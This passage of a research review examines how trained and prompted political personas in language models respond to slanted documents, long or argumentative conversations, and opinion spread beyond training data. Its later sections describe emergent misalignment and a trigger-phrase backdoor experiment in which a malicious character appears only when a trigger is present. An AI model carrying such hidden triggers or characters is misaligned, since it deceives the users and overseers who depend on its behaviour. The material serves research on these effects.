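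None of these results measures whether the personas stayed in character. Van Mulders and colleagues describe them as consistently partisan but did not score each party's stance from round to round. They also left comparisons with models lacking persona training or retrieval to future work. Gemma without persona training might have negotiated in much the same way if its prompt had included a party's name and the same passages. Each store also held the manifesto used to train its persona, so the simulation mostly tested the easy case in which weights and documents agree.

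### A mediator with a party's persona

In Belgium, the politician who leads coalition talks is called the formateur and usually comes from the largest party. The simulated mediator followed this custom, using the N-VA adapter with a prompt to act as a neutral broker. The prompt also included each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of how often that party's seats turn a losing combination of parties into a majority.

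In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues used Gemma without an adapter as the mediator. It favoured moderate parties even though it had the power indices, whereas the version with the N-VA adapter preserved the parties' bargaining power. They give no numbers for this comparison. If the result holds up, the preference for moderation in the ordinary assistant's weights had more effect than the explicit information about power in its prompt. But the N-VA adapter could simply favour N-VA, and because N-VA is the largest party, that would look much the same as respecting bargaining power.

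The final agreements do not settle the question. Van Mulders and colleagues gave a party three points for each provision taken directly from its manifesto, two for a weakened version and one for one that combined its position with those of other parties.

| Party | Share of influence points | Share of the coalition's seats |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

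N-VA came first in every run but had less influence than its share of seats would suggest. However, the three parties together held 70 of the 124 seats in parliament, and the coalition would have lost its majority if any one of them had left. If power is measured that way, the parties were equal, and N-VA had more than its third of the influence. Giving the mediator each party's adapter in turn, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of N-VA's lead came from the mediator.

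### One-sided documents and ordinary models

Several studies from 2026 examined how slanted documents affect a model's answers. They tested models without a trained persona, so they show how large the effect is before persona training strengthens or weakens it.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured this pull most directly. They took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added accurate but one-sided documents to the search collection. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five search results. A judge scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table shows the average scores. Without added documents, the average was +0.043.

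| Added documents as a share of those on the topic | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The model read more slanted text than these shares suggest. At the 18.9% share, the five passages in the prompt included an average of 1.7 added documents when those documents were supporting, and 1.4 when they were opposing. So replacing roughly a third of the evidence produced a shift of about a third of a point. Four other models shifted in the same directions, although Gemma 4 31B reached only −0.095 with opposing documents.

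Yang and colleagues then tested two remedies at the 18.9% level. Telling the model that its sources might be unbalanced reduced the scores only to +0.256 and −0.291. Giving it two supporting passages, two opposing ones and one neutral one had a larger effect, bringing the scores to +0.153 and +0.038. Using both remedies brought them close to zero.

When a party persona searches only its own party's manifesto, all its evidence comes from one side, so retrieval could produce much of the partisanship that a developer attributes to training.

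Repetition can strengthen the effect. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested four models on 200 contested yes-or-no questions, giving them up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answer in 63–68% of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 70–77% when the documents were paraphrases of a single text. A manifesto that repeats a promise in its introduction, main text and summary could have a similar effect by filling several of the five places in the prompt.

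Asking a model which document influenced it is an unreliable check. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one that most affected Llama 3.1 70B's answer. The model identified that document for only 26% of questions.

The evidence from similarity scores is weaker. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions with and without academic articles about COVID-19 treatments, some of which promoted drugs that health authorities had not approved. When the models were given articles promoting disputed treatments, the average similarity in meaning between their answers and those articles rose from 0.80 to 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. For articles emphasising research ethics, it stayed at 0.78.

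An answer can resemble a document because it covers the same points, even if it disagrees with the conclusion. The prompt also told the models to use only the retrieved text, so some increase in similarity was almost inevitable. In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), Salari, Amamou and colleagues found that an instruction to stay neutral lowered the similarity but did not remove it. They acknowledge that human evaluation may be needed to confirm such results.

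Giving a model articles from both sides does not remove the slant of each from its answers. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had models answer 1,907 questions using one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers identified facts whose selection or emphasis could sway readers, then counted how many appeared in the answers. Llama 2 7B reproduced 55% of these facts from the left-leaning articles, 57% from the centrist ones and 60% from the right-leaning ones. Across the models, the share was slightly higher for right-leaning articles than for centrist ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

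Lai and colleagues also combined retrieval with DPO, but to reduce slant rather than to create a persona. Their preference pairs rewarded answers with fewer slanted facts. In Llama 2 7B, such facts fell from 7.9% of the answer to 2.6%, and in Qwen2 7B from 10.0% to 2.4%. But the models had mostly learned to say less, so the share of the articles' neutral information that reached the answers also fell, from 45% to 23% in Llama and from 54% to 21% in Qwen.

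On another of the study's measures, the trained models still reproduced 57–69% of each side's slanted facts, which is hard to reconcile with this account, in which shorter answers contain a much smaller proportion of them. Even so, the loss of neutral information is a useful warning that a DPO persona could appear to resist its opponents' documents when it has only learned to take less from any document.

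### How to test a persona against documents

A direct test would ask each persona the same questions with no documents, with passages from its own side, with passages from the opposing side, and with an equal mixture of the two. The starting model would also answer them, with and without a prompt asking for the persona. Versions trained with SFT alone and DPO alone would show what each method contributes. The passages from the two sides should match in number and length and not repeat the same promise, and their order in the mixture should vary.

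Yang and colleagues' scoring method could measure stance if +1 meant a left-wing answer and −1 a right-wing one. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

| | No documents | Left-wing documents | Right-wing documents | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing persona | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Right-wing persona | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Starting model, no persona prompt | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

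The difference between the two middle columns shows how far the documents move the model. It is 1.0 for the starting model, 0.6 for the right-wing persona and 0.4 for the left-wing one, so in this example training has made both personas harder to move. The two personas are 1.4 apart without documents and 1.0 apart when both are given left-wing ones.

Stance alone can't show whether a persona has understood what it read. The test also needs a score for faithfulness, meaning whether the answer describes the documents correctly, and a count of how many of their main points it covers. With the opponent's documents, the two scores together separate four outcomes:

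| | Describes the documents correctly | Misrepresents them |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its stance** | Disagrees with what the opponent really proposes | Stays in character but misleads the user |
| **Changes its stance** | The documents have overridden the persona | Loses both the persona and the facts |

The instruction in the prompt should be the same in every condition, because it can decide the result. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use only the document, they nearly always followed it, even though it was false. When told to answer from their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A persona told to "answer as the party" may behave differently from one told to "answer from these passages", so the test should include both. People should check a sample of the judge's scores without knowing which persona or documents produced each answer.

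Two more sets of questions would cover the remaining cases from the start of this section. The first would ask about subjects on which a party has changed its position since the manifesto used in training. The right answer depends on the purpose, since a simulation of the 2019 talks should keep the old position, while a service for today's voters should follow the new document. The second set would ask about subjects that neither the training data nor the retrieved passages cover. The persona should then say that its party has no stated position, and each specific promise it makes would count as an invention.

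## Whether personas hold over long or hostile conversations

A retrieved document can override a persona within a single answer. A conversation can wear a persona down more gradually, through four kinds of pressure:

- The conversation goes on for a long time, without anyone challenging the persona.
- The user tells the model to drop the role.
- The conversation already contains answers in another voice, for instance because a developer loaded the persona's adapter halfway through.
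- The user argues against the persona's views, or mentions supporting the other side.

A persona may withstand one of these and give way to another, so each needs its own test.

Preference pairs usually don't prepare a model for long or hostile conversations. Maiya et al. and Van Mulders et al., for example, built theirs from single user messages with no earlier conversation. By the twentieth turn, the model is responding to the latest message plus nineteen earlier exchanges, which is unlike anything in the pairs. The pairs also don't include chosen answers that stay in character after a user objects, or rejected answers that give in.

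The training can still carry over, because the same changed weights compute every answer. But a high success rate on first answers can fall sharply later in a conversation. Suppose a left-wing persona gives the left-wing answer 97% of the time at first, which is a log-odds of about 3.5. If the earlier conversation lowers the log-odds by 3, the persona gives that answer only about 62% of the time.

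### Training a character to describe itself

After DPO, Maiya and colleagues trained the model on texts it had written about itself. They wanted it to pick up finer details of the character than their ten-line constitution contained.

Most of these texts are self-reflections. The DPO-trained model answered ten prompts 1,000 times each, for a total of 10,000 texts per character. The tasks included writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, a diary entry and a letter to an earlier version of itself. The model had the constitution in its system prompt while writing, but Maiya and colleagues removed it before training. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

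The other 2,000 texts are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the same character. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, and longer ones often became too esoteric to follow. The program swapped the speakers' labels after each turn, so the model always wrote as the assistant. In half the conversations the copies could talk about anything, and in the other half the system prompt invited them to reflect on themselves.

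The model then went through SFT on all 12,000 texts, which contain about 8 million tokens. The DPO stage used about 6 million. An LLM judge found the model's answers after SFT more coherent than those of the DPO-only model in 75–88% of comparisons, depending on the starting model.

The model was trained to stay in character over several turns only in the self-conversations. However, both speakers had the same character, so neither had any reason to challenge it.

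### Instructions to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the models would stay in character when directly asked to stop. They added eight instructions, one at a time, to each of 500 ordinary prompts. The instructions included "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only" and "Only respond in a way that feels most like you."

They compared four ways of producing the characters: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, DPO alone, and DPO followed by the second stage. They ran their character classifier on the answers and scored it with F1, which combines how many of a character's answers the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that character. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 11 characters would give about 0.09.

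Prompted characters often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steered characters stayed in character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained characters had the highest average scores, and those with both stages of training did better than those with DPO alone.

The steering result may depend partly on its settings. Maiya and colleagues chose the steering strengths by hand, and needed 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma to get similar effects. A better setting might have improved the result for Qwen.

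The eight instructions also differ in what they tell the model to do. "Respond in the way you would normally" fairly tests whether training has changed the model's default, because a trained character's normal response is in character. But three of the instructions call for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic after one of these has ignored a reasonable instruction. Averaging over all eight counts both kinds of persistence equally, so the model with the highest score isn't necessarily the best.

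### Earlier turns in another voice

Language models tend to continue a text in the voice it already has. Maiya and colleagues tested this by having the untrained model answer a user's first message and the trained model answer the follow-up, "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the character in the second answer.

| F1 score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
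|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on self-reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO on single-turn pairs alone kept most answers in character, but the earlier answer still drew some back towards the ordinary assistant persona. The second stage closed more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score in all three models.

It is less clear why the second stage helped. The self-conversations gave the model practice with multi-turn conversation, and the self-reflections may have tied the character more closely to the model's description of itself. The second stage also more than doubled the amount of training. Maiya and colleagues did not report this test for models trained on each type of text alone, or for a model given the same amount of extra single-turn data. They suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the self-written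 texts to find out.

The test is also mild. It has only two turns, and "Tell me more" expresses no disagreement. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Most of the 11 characters differ mainly in manner, which a classifier can recognise from a few words. A political persona could keep its party's rhetoric while abandoning the party's position, and this test would miss the failure.

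### What length does to a prompted persona

The evidence on long conversations comes from prompted personas. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

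An LLM judge rated every answer for knowledge of the character, style, and whether the model stayed in role. In the interviews, the ratings fell significantly below their starting level only in the final rounds. In the conversations about ordinary tasks, they had fallen significantly by round 7 and did not recover.

Even the longest conversations, at 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, were well within every model's limit, so the persona prompt was not cut off. Length also doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of conversation, because the difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared them at the same number of tokens. An interview keeps bringing up the character, whereas a request for a recipe gives the model little reason to play it.

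The models drifted back towards their ordinary behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for word patterns that distinguished each persona's answers from the same model's answers without a persona. One such pattern for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, was "Magnificent". They found 41% fewer of these patterns after a full conversation than at the start. Larger models lost less of their persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

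This drift may reinforce itself. Once a persona has given a few answers that sound like the ordinary assistant, those answers can influence the ones that follow. That would help explain why the personas did not recover, although the study did not test it.

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tracked two prompted styles over 100 turns. The sarcastic style mocked the user while giving sound advice, and the cold one avoided all warmth. They used a language model to write 100 sets of user messages in advance, then replayed each set to three models, with each style and with no persona. An LLM judge scored the resulting 90,000 answers on seven-point scales.

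The table shows how far each style was from the same model's default. For sarcasm, the distance is the average across harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For coldness, it is the average across empathic language and how human the model seemed.

| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
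| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini lost only 4%. The cold style faded in every model, by 15% to 28%. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic models moved 0.67 points towards their defaults when talking about entertainment, but 1.55 points when talking about finance, medicine or mental health.

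Reani and colleagues interpret the drift as the influence of the developers' alignment training. Their experiment can't confirm this because it included no models without that training. They also used a sliding window, which drops older parts of a long conversation, and did not report its size. If the window sometimes dropped the persona prompt, the software would have partly caused the drift. Gemini's steady sarcasm makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Gemini could have been imitating its own recent answers.

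A trained persona doesn't depend on a prompt that can be dropped or buried under later messages, so there is good reason to expect it to last longer than a prompted one. But neither study included a trained persona, and Maiya and colleagues' test stopped after two turns, so there is no direct evidence that a trained persona would last for 100 turns.

### Arguments against a political stance

In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) ran the best test of trained political personas under argument. Most of the 12 models they studied leaned left, so they made right-leaning ones by applying DPO to left-leaning models, using about 2,000 right-leaning preference pairs from Agiza and colleagues.

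Each model responded to 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, each in three versions: the statement alone, the statement with an argument for it, and the reversed statement with an argument for the reversal. A DeepSeek model wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions that pressed the reader to agree. Kabir and colleagues called a stance stable if the model took the same side in all three versions.

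| Models | Left-wing, stable | Left-wing, unstable | Right-wing, stable | Right-wing, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 37.5% | 34.9% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| Right-leaning | 13.2% | 21.1% | 44.7% | 21.1% |

The right-leaning models changed sides on 42% of the statements and the left-leaning ones on 52%. With so few models and statements, this difference is within the margin of error, so the trained personas were about as firm as ordinary assistants.

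The right-leaning models' stances were most stable where training had worked. When these models took a right-wing stance, it was stable about two-thirds of the time. They still took a left-wing stance on about a third of the statements, and most of those stances were unstable.

How stable the starting model's stance is on a topic helps to predict whether DPO can change it. Where the stance was left-wing but unstable, training produced a stable right-wing one about 58% of the time. Reversals of stable left-wing stances were much rarer. Llama 2 13B showed stable stances in both directions, before and after training, on only one of the 19 topics, Llama 3.1 8B on two, and Llama 2 7B on six. A developer could therefore run this test on the starting model to see which topics are likely to need more preference pairs.

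Kabir and colleagues also told the models to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. These instructions failed to produce stable stances in opposite directions on 89% of the topics for one right-leaning model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. This test is the closest any of these studies comes to asking a trained political persona to drop its role.

However, the test may not distinguish persuasion from a habit of agreeing. The counter-argument comes with a reversed statement, so a model that agrees with everything would accept both the original and its opposite, and would count as unstable even if the argument had no effect. Presenting the reversed statement without an argument would separate the two. Each argument also appeared in a single prompt, which is a weaker challenge than a user who keeps arguing for ten turns.

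Some stances may have changed because the model never expressed them consistently. Kabir and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each original statement and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The stances with the most varied answers were more likely to change under argument. In the best case, this measure ranked a stance that changed above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

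### Users who reveal their politics

A model may change its answer even when the prompt contains no argument. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten ordinary assistants on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the political signals in the prompt and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

In some tests, only a politically loaded term changed, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Averaged over all the models, this moved the answers by 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the matched questions for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

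Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, of 1.14 points. This is harder to interpret because the two sides' questions made different claims, so a model that agreed with one and disagreed with the other may have been judging both by the same standard.

Another test kept the questions the same but varied the prompt's description of the user, which combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education. Ideology had by far the largest effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models tested, 0.61 points in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

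None of these models had a trained persona, and each prompt was separate from the others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not identify which stage of training causes the effect. But a persona that inherits the effect would be a problem for political simulations, where every party states its politics in nearly every turn. Two personas could drift towards each other because each adapts to its opponent, and the result would look like a compromise.

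The effect of loaded terms is another reason to test a right-wing persona on questions that use left-wing vocabulary, especially if its training questions came from conservative posts.

### A model and a user with different values

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, studied what happens when a user keeps pushing a model towards a different value. They chose two conflicts between legitimate values, one between independence (self-direction) and security, and the other between concern for everyone's welfare (universalism) and personal power. Another language model played the user for ten turns.

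All three assistant models favoured self-direction and universalism by default. Liscio and colleagues used system prompts or activation steering to push the assistant towards one value, while a simulated user argued for the same value or the opposite one. They measured the result with a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate values from a model's activations. The score is the probe's estimate for one value minus its estimate for the opposite value.

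When the assistant and the user argued for opposing values, the value that the model favoured by default prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It usually made no difference which side argued for it.

The system prompt's effect often faded during the conversation. With a system prompt favouring self-direction and a user favouring security, Qwen3 14B scored 2.10 on its first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama 3.1 70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Qwen's positive average over the whole conversation obscures its early drop.

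Activation steering resisted this drift better but sometimes made the text incoherent. When it pushed Qwen towards valuing security while the user favoured self-direction, the answers fell into loops. An LLM judge gave them 21.5 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 80.4 when a system prompt promoted security.

Liscio and colleagues applied the probe to the last token of the whole conversation so far, which includes the user's messages, so part of the score could reflect what the user had said. They also did not check the scores against human judgements.

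If the model's default usually overrides the persona, training has an advantage over prompting because it can change the default. But the change would have to be thorough. Kabir and colleagues' right-leaning models still gave left-wing answers to about a third of the statements, and on those subjects the default might work against the persona. Liscio and colleagues did not test fine-tuned personas, so this is a prediction.

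### When holding firm is a fault

Kabir and colleagues count any change of side as instability, however strong the argument that prompted it. A model that ignored the user's messages, including good evidence against its position, would therefore get a perfect score.

How a persona should respond to disagreement depends on what the user has said. Suppose a party persona defends a rent freeze and cites a figure for the number of empty homes. If the user shows that the figure is wrong, the persona should correct it. It can still defend the rent freeze, because the party's case may also rest on other facts and on its view of fairness. Dropping the policy because the user sounded annoyed would be inconsistent.

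| What the user does | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an objection without a reason | The position and the facts | Nothing |
| Mentions voting for another party | The position and the facts | The examples and the emphasis |
| Shows that a figure is wrong | The party's aims | The figure, and any argument that relied on it |
| Makes a strong argument about values | The party's position | How fully the persona acknowledges the argument |
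| Asks for a neutral explanation | The facts | The tone, and the role if the developer allows it |

Whether a persona should hold its position under pressure also depends on its purpose. A voting advice service should report a party's position however hard the user argues, because the party has not changed its mind. The negotiators in the Flemish coalition simulation had to make concessions to reach an agreement. One of Maiya and colleagues' 11 characters is a sycophant who always agrees with the user, so it stays in character by giving in.

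None of these studies measured consistency and stubbornness separately. Factual corrections offer the simplest way to do it. A tester could challenge the persona's factual claims with equal numbers of true and false corrections, matched for length and confidence, and calculate

discrimination = share of true corrections accepted − share of false corrections accepted

The score is the percentage of true corrections a persona accepts minus the percentage of false ones it accepts. A persona that accepts 90% of the true corrections and 10% of the false ones scores 80 percentage points, while one that accepts or rejects every correction scores 0. Half of the true corrections should help the persona's own side and half its opponents, because a persona that accepts only those that help its own side is being partisan about facts.

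Arguments about values have no agreed correct answers to score against, so they need a different measure. People from both sides could rate how strong each argument is. The tester would then record separately whether the persona keeps its position and whether it responds to the argument. A good party persona would keep its position against both weak and strong arguments, but concede more points to the strong ones. Repeating an objection without any argument would serve as the control.

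The test should use only questions that the persona answers consistently across, say, 20 new conversations, because random variation would otherwise look like persuasion. The starting model should go through the same conversations, as the default models did in Reani and colleagues' experiment, to show whether the persona is moving towards the old assistant or towards the user.

Finally, the tester could change the subject after the argument and ask a question on which the persona has a known view. If the persona conceded one point but still answers the new question as it would in a new conversation, the concession was a response to the argument. If it now sounds like the ordinary assistant on every subject, the argument has caused the model to lose the persona altogether.

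## Spread to opinions that were never trained

Persona training can change a model's opinions on subjects that the persona's training data didn't cover. These extra opinions come from associations already in the starting model. A developer might welcome them in a party persona, since no set of preference pairs can cover all of a party's views, but they may not match the party's actual positions. Suppose a persona is trained on the economic promises of a liberal party that favours free markets and lenient sentencing. If training on free-market answers also pushes the model towards harsh sentencing, the persona will misstate the party's position on crime as fluently as it states its position on tax.

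The strongest evidence for this kind of spread comes from SFT. The evidence on preference optimisation is thinner and points in different directions.

### From economics to criminal justice

Graham and colleagues call the effect ideological generalisation. For each of their 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in one reply. Its instructions banned any mention of parties, politicians and culture-war topics, so the three sets of answers should differ little except in standpoint. The researchers then used SFT to train GPT-4.1 separately on each set. They also trained models on 100 casual questions about music, where the right-coded answers expressed a preference for country and the left-coded ones for pop, indie and hip-hop.

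Their first measure, breadth, is the range of subjects on which a model's politics change. GPT-4.1 acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each prompt,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

They averaged the shifts within each subject area and counted an area if its average differed significantly from zero. Their second measure, amplification, compares fine-tuning with a prompt that contains a few of the same examples:

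amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift with five training examples in the prompt

Training on the left-leaning economics answers shifted the model's opinions outside economics by an average of +0.168, and training on the right-leaning ones shifted them by −0.186. A separate average over ten areas, from criminal justice to cultural taste, is 0.20 for both. The table compares the datasets by this ten-area average.

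| Training data (SFT on GPT-4.1) | Examples | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | 200 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Economics, assistant tone | 200 | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| Practical business and finance | 62 | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Musical taste | 100 | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Published think-tank explainers | 147 right, 92 left | −0.07 | +0.11 |

Both academic economics models shifted significantly in all ten areas. The largest change was the right-leaning model's shift of −0.32 on criminal justice. Even answers about food and drink shifted, by −0.11 and +0.14. Answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by only −0.02 and +0.05. The models also kept their ability at school mathematics, so the shifts don't come from general damage to the models.

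Training on balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by 0.05. The original model leaned left, so the even-handed answers may have pulled it towards the centre. About a quarter of the right-leaning model's shift could therefore come from losing its original left lean rather than from gaining a right one.

Some of these results could have come from using a judge in the same family as the trained model, so Graham and colleagues rescored the answers with three other judges. Their scores agreed closely on which areas moved and in which direction, but not on how far. GPT-4o's scores showed a larger shift for the left-leaning model (+0.24 against −0.14), while Claude Sonnet 5's showed a larger one for the right-leaning model (−0.21 against +0.15). It is therefore unclear from these scores which side's data has the stronger effect.

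The spread also appeared in tests that did not use a judge. Given 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded one 70% of the time before training. After training, the left-leaning economics model chose it 86% of the time, the balanced one 59% and the right-leaning one 42%. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool, the original model agreed most with the Greens. The model trained on right-coded musical taste agreed most, at 89%, with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

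The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics answers shifted it by +0.09, and training on right-leaning ones shifted it by −0.04. But balanced answers shifted it further right, by −0.06, so the judge's scores give no evidence that the right-leaning content moved Gemma to the right. The forced-choice test gives some evidence that it did, because Gemma picked the left-coded answer 39% of the time before training, 32% after training on the balanced data and 21% after training on the right-leaning data.

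### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also used leading questions to look for extreme views. In response, some right-leaning models made pseudoscientific claims about race and intelligence or repeated antisemitic ideas, and some left-leaning ones defended political violence. The economics and music data don't mention these subjects. A judge scored the answers to 85 far-right and 85 far-left prompts from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

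| Model | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Music, right-coded | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, left-coded | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Ideology explains only part of this increase. The right-leaning economics model also gave more extreme answers to far-left prompts, and the balanced model scored as high as the right-leaning one on far-right prompts. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow set of confident answers may make a model more likely to go along with leading questions. In a rerun of the far-right prompts with five answers each instead of three, however, the right-leaning model scored higher, at 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.14 for the original. The balanced model's increase over the original was still more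 than half as large as the right-leaning model's.

### Why a narrow set of answers spreads

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of speaker would give the answers in its training data, then answers other questions as that speaker would. This fits Marks, Lindsey and Olah's account, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects among them. Someone who defends low capital taxes in academic prose probably has predictable views on policing, and the pretraining data contain plenty of writing by such people.

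Some of the outputs sound like a particular kind of person. The right-leaning economics model engaged with race science when a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. Another model, trained on 150 answers by a snobbish lover of classical music, moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment, a mixture that fits a certain kind of professor better than a political party. However, Graham and colleagues noticed these patterns by reading answers, and say the cause is still an open question.

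Better evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Insecure code contains no opinions about women, so the model must have generalised from something more abstract than the content, possibly the kind of assistant that would give a user dangerous code without a warning.

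Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested this idea more directly. They treat character as a hidden variable, a lasting disposition that training changes and that affects answers on every subject. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One dataset had answers from an evil character, and a comparison dataset had answers that were simply wrong. Models trained on the evil character's answers also showed that character on other subjects, and their scores on a general knowledge test stayed almost unchanged. Training on the wrong answers lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment.

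That comparison is somewhat biased towards the character explanation, because Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical. Bad medical advice given in good faith would not count. Their second experiment is more useful for persona work. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase, and on 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The character appeared strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent. A persona's untrained opinions could likewise stay hidden until a question happens to be worded like the training data.

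Training might also favour a broad change over a narrow one because the broad change is easier to learn. The review *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues trained a model to misbehave on only one subject by penalising movement away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave more generally, a solution that fits the data better for the same amount of change in the weights. Similarly, it may be easier for a model to learn to be a right-wing speaker than to become right-wing about taxes while keeping its other opinions unchanged.

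The rival account explains the spread without assuming a speaker. A language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Graham and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, who explain emergent misalignment this way. In their account, training on one feature also strengthens the features that overlap with it. As an invented example, suppose the directions for free markets and harsh sentencing have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Moving the model's internal state 2 units towards free markets then also moves it 0.6 units towards harsh sentencing, even if no imaginable speaker holds both views.

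The overlap account better explains a result from Graham and colleagues, who asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Left-trained models chose "left" more often than the original model did, and right-trained models chose "right" slightly more often. Imitating a type of speaker, such as an economist, would not explain a preference for right turns, so overlap between two meanings of the word is the more likely explanation. The mixed opinions of the classical music model fit the speaker account better. The two accounts are compatible, since a type of speaker could be one of the overlapping features.

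Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that different political topics share. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on left- or right-leaning answers about one topic at a time (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science). For each topic, they compared the activity of individual neurons in the left and right versions. They labelled neurons that differed strongly on all six topics "general political neurons". These made up about 4.35% of the total, compared with about 0.65% for neurons tied to single topics.

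Zhang and colleagues then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model as it generated text. Copying the general neurons moved its answers to the right on every topic, whereas copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. This is good evidence that training on one topic changes parts of the model that also affect its answers on other topics. It is weaker evidence that those parts represent politics itself, because most of the neurons were in the top layers, close to the output, where copying activity may partly copy the words the right-leaning model was about to produce.

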